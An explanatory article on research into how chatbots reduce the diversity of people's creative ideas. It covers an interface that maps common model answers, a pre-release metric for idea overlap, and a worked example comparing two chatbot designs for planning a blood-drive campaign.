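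A useful question draws attention to something the person hadn't considered but leaves several answers open. "Where else do people need to see in the dark?" could lead from a car camera to caving, watching wildlife or looking after a baby. "How could you turn this into an app?" limits the answers to software. A framework becomes restrictive when people keep following its steps after the steps have stopped helping. Someone who feels they must try all seven parts of SCAMPER on a shoe may spend the whole two minutes combining and reversing it and never think about the leather.

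A chatbot can narrow a group's ideas by asking everyone the same question, even a good one. If it asks every inventor how to make their product more sustainable, many will suggest recycled plastic. This may be why the question group's product ideas were less varied than those from free chat, though Maier and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Researchers could check a question in advance by asking a few dozen people and counting the different approaches they suggest.

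Study modes in chatbots use questions and hints to guide students towards a solution instead of handing it over. Hints protected students' later exam results in the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues. But a hint for a mathematics problem works if it leads every student to the correct answer, while a hint for a short story fails if it leads every student to the same story. A company that tests a study mode only on exam results therefore won't find out whether it narrows students' ideas.

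Some widely used creative tools resemble the help that the tips and rewriting groups received. Maier and colleagues point to Figma's Jambot and Microsoft's Copilot in Word, which suggest content or write drafts on request. They suspect that such tools make people's work more alike, but they didn't test either product.

To test whether questions help people search on their own, researchers would have to compare prepared strategies, questions about a person's own idea, and direct answers, keeping the amount of reading about the same. They would then need to give participants a new task without AI, preferably on another day.

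### Showing people which answers are common

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes an interface that shows users the answers a model tends to produce. It runs a request 12 times and maps the answers, with similar ones close together and a yellow zone marking where most fall. Users can add their own draft to see how close it is to that zone, and a slider lets them generate text further from the common answers.

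The slider changes how the program scores each possible next token. It uses a larger model and a smaller one:

new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

where the slider sets λ. Suppose the next word in a slogan could be "hero", which scores 5 with the larger model and 4 with the smaller one, or "queue", which scores 4 and 1. With λ at 0, "hero" wins by 5 to 4. With λ at 0.6, the scores are 2.6 and 3.4, so "queue" wins. Obvious words tend to score well with both models and so lose the most. The program also penalises phrases that several of the 12 answers share, and rules out words that the larger model considers very unlikely. In tests without safeguards of this last kind, the text became incoherent.

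At a strong setting, creative texts were nearly twice as far from the centre of the common answers as ordinary texts were (a cosine distance of 0.50 compared with 0.27). They also differed more from each other (0.49 compared with 0.40), so they hadn't all converged on the same alternative.

Sixteen people then scored finished texts on five-point scales. They rated the strongly altered texts more useful than ordinary ones (3.60 vs. 3.10) and more coherent (3.92 vs. 3.48). The altered texts also scored higher for originality, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.062). None of the 16 used the interface to write, so the study can't show whether the interface helps people find their own ideas.

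Before the researchers explained the map's yellow zone, only four of the 16 participants understood that it marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. Someone who made that mistake could use the map to pick the same idea as everyone else. Khan and Wester recommend labelling the zone clearly as common, not good. Telling people to avoid the zone may also help, as a similar instruction did with the list of common uses for a tyre.

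The 12 answers also come from one small model, so they show what that model tends to write, not what other people have submitted. A writer could stay far from the yellow zone and still choose an idea that is popular among people who use a different chatbot.

### Estimating the effect before release

Experiments with people take time and money, and a company may have many versions of a model to compare. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a quicker check that a developer can run before releasing a model:

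1. Choose a creative task, such as writing a slogan for a new smartphone.
2. Collect answers from people working without AI.
3. Have the model answer the same request about 50 times.
4. Choose a measure of how much two answers overlap, from 0 to 1.
5. Average the overlap over pairs of human answers (κ_H) and over pairs of model answers (κ_A).

The developer can then calculate two numbers:

Δ = max(0, κ_A − κ_H)

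ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

Δ is the model's extra overlap. ρ compares the model's variety with people's. A ρ of 1 means the two are equally varied, and 0.5 means the model's answers are half as varied. The human answers are needed because some tasks allow little variety, whoever does them.

Azad and Baten compared 659 smartphone slogans from 95 people with slogans by GPT-5.4. Their main measure of overlap between slogans was (1 + cosine) / 2, which rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1. On average, the model's slogans scored 0.33 higher than people's (Δ), and their distance from the maximum score of 1 was 0.18 times as large (ρ). These figures imply an average cosine of about 0.19 between people's slogans and 0.86 between the model's.

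The tests also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two more tasks, writing short stories and thinking of uses for objects. All nine combinations of model and task had a ρ below 1. The estimates of overlap hardly changed between 40 and 50 model answers, so a developer doesn't need a large sample to estimate it.

However, the result depends heavily on the measure. When the task was to think of uses for objects, Azad and Baten found a ρ of 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using embeddings, but 0.72 when they counted only whether two answers described the same basic use. Much of the gap measured with embeddings may come from similar phrasing. A company that wants to know whether its model narrows ideas should include a measure that ignores wording.

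Developers can use the same check to compare possible fixes. When Azad and Baten had GPT-5.4 write slogans with 32 personality profiles, ρ rose from 0.18 to about 0.93. The profiles raised ρ in eight of the nine combinations, and higher temperatures raised it in all nine.

Azad and Baten go on to estimate how the problem grows with the number of users. If X other people use the same model, they put the share of an idea's distinctiveness value that its author loses at

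1 − e^(−XΔ)

Under the formula, ten other users would eliminate 96% of that value for the GPT-5.4 slogans. This is hard to believe, because the formula treats Δ, a difference in average embedding similarity, as the probability that two slogans clash. Two slogans can also sound alike without making each other worthless. The formula makes more sense when the measure records whether two answers share a basic idea, because the average overlap is then the probability that they do.

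The check also leaves out everything users do with an answer, such as rejecting it, rewriting it or adding details of their own. It can't score a chatbot that only asks questions, because such a chatbot produces no finished ideas to compare. Azad and Baten recommend using the check to choose which designs to test in experiments with people, not to replace those experiments.

### One request, two designs

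Suppose Nadia is organising a blood drive at her university and asks a chatbot for campaign ideas. A chatbot that gives direct answers replies with five finished campaigns. The first has the slogan "Be a hero" and posters of students in red capes. She likes it, asks for the poster text and is done in ten minutes. Tom, who is organising a blood drive at another university, types almost the same request and also gets a campaign with capes. Both have a usable campaign, and neither knows about the other's.

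A chatbot built from the tested elements would first ask Nadia for three ideas of her own. She writes down free pizza, donating with a friend, and a contest between departments, and decides to develop the second. The chatbot mentions that drawing the blood usually takes about ten minutes and asks where students already spend that long together. Nadia thinks of the queue at the campus café and imagines posters along it that say "You could have given blood by now".

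The chatbot offers ideas only after this. It has planned five directions, including humour, patients' stories and fear of needles, and developed an idea in each separately. Nadia hadn't considered people afraid of needles. She doesn't like the chatbot's idea for them, a cartoon needle with a friendly face, but she adds an afternoon when nervous students can look around and ask questions without donating.

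Finally, the chatbot runs her original request 12 times without any of these details. It tells her that nine of the answers involve heroes or capes and none involves a queue. It labels the hero theme "common" and explains that this doesn't mean good or bad. Nadia could still choose capes, because a familiar message might bring in more donors, which matters more for a blood drive than originality.

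All this takes her time and effort. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote their own ideas first took about two minutes longer. In the car experiment, people found it about as demanding to answer questions as to work alone, and much more demanding than to accept a rewrite. If the posters are due at the printer in ten minutes, Nadia may have good reason to go straight to the finished ideas, and the chatbot should let her.

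Some evidence supports each element, but no experiment has tested them together. Researchers could randomly assign one of the two chatbots to each of a few hundred organisers, compare the campaigns between universities, and ask everyone to design a new campaign without AI a week later. The comparison between universities would matter even if Nadia and the others loved the second chatbot, because that chatbot could still lead organisers to similar campaigns. If it also tells Tom about the ten minutes and asks him the same question, he may well put his posters beside a café queue too.
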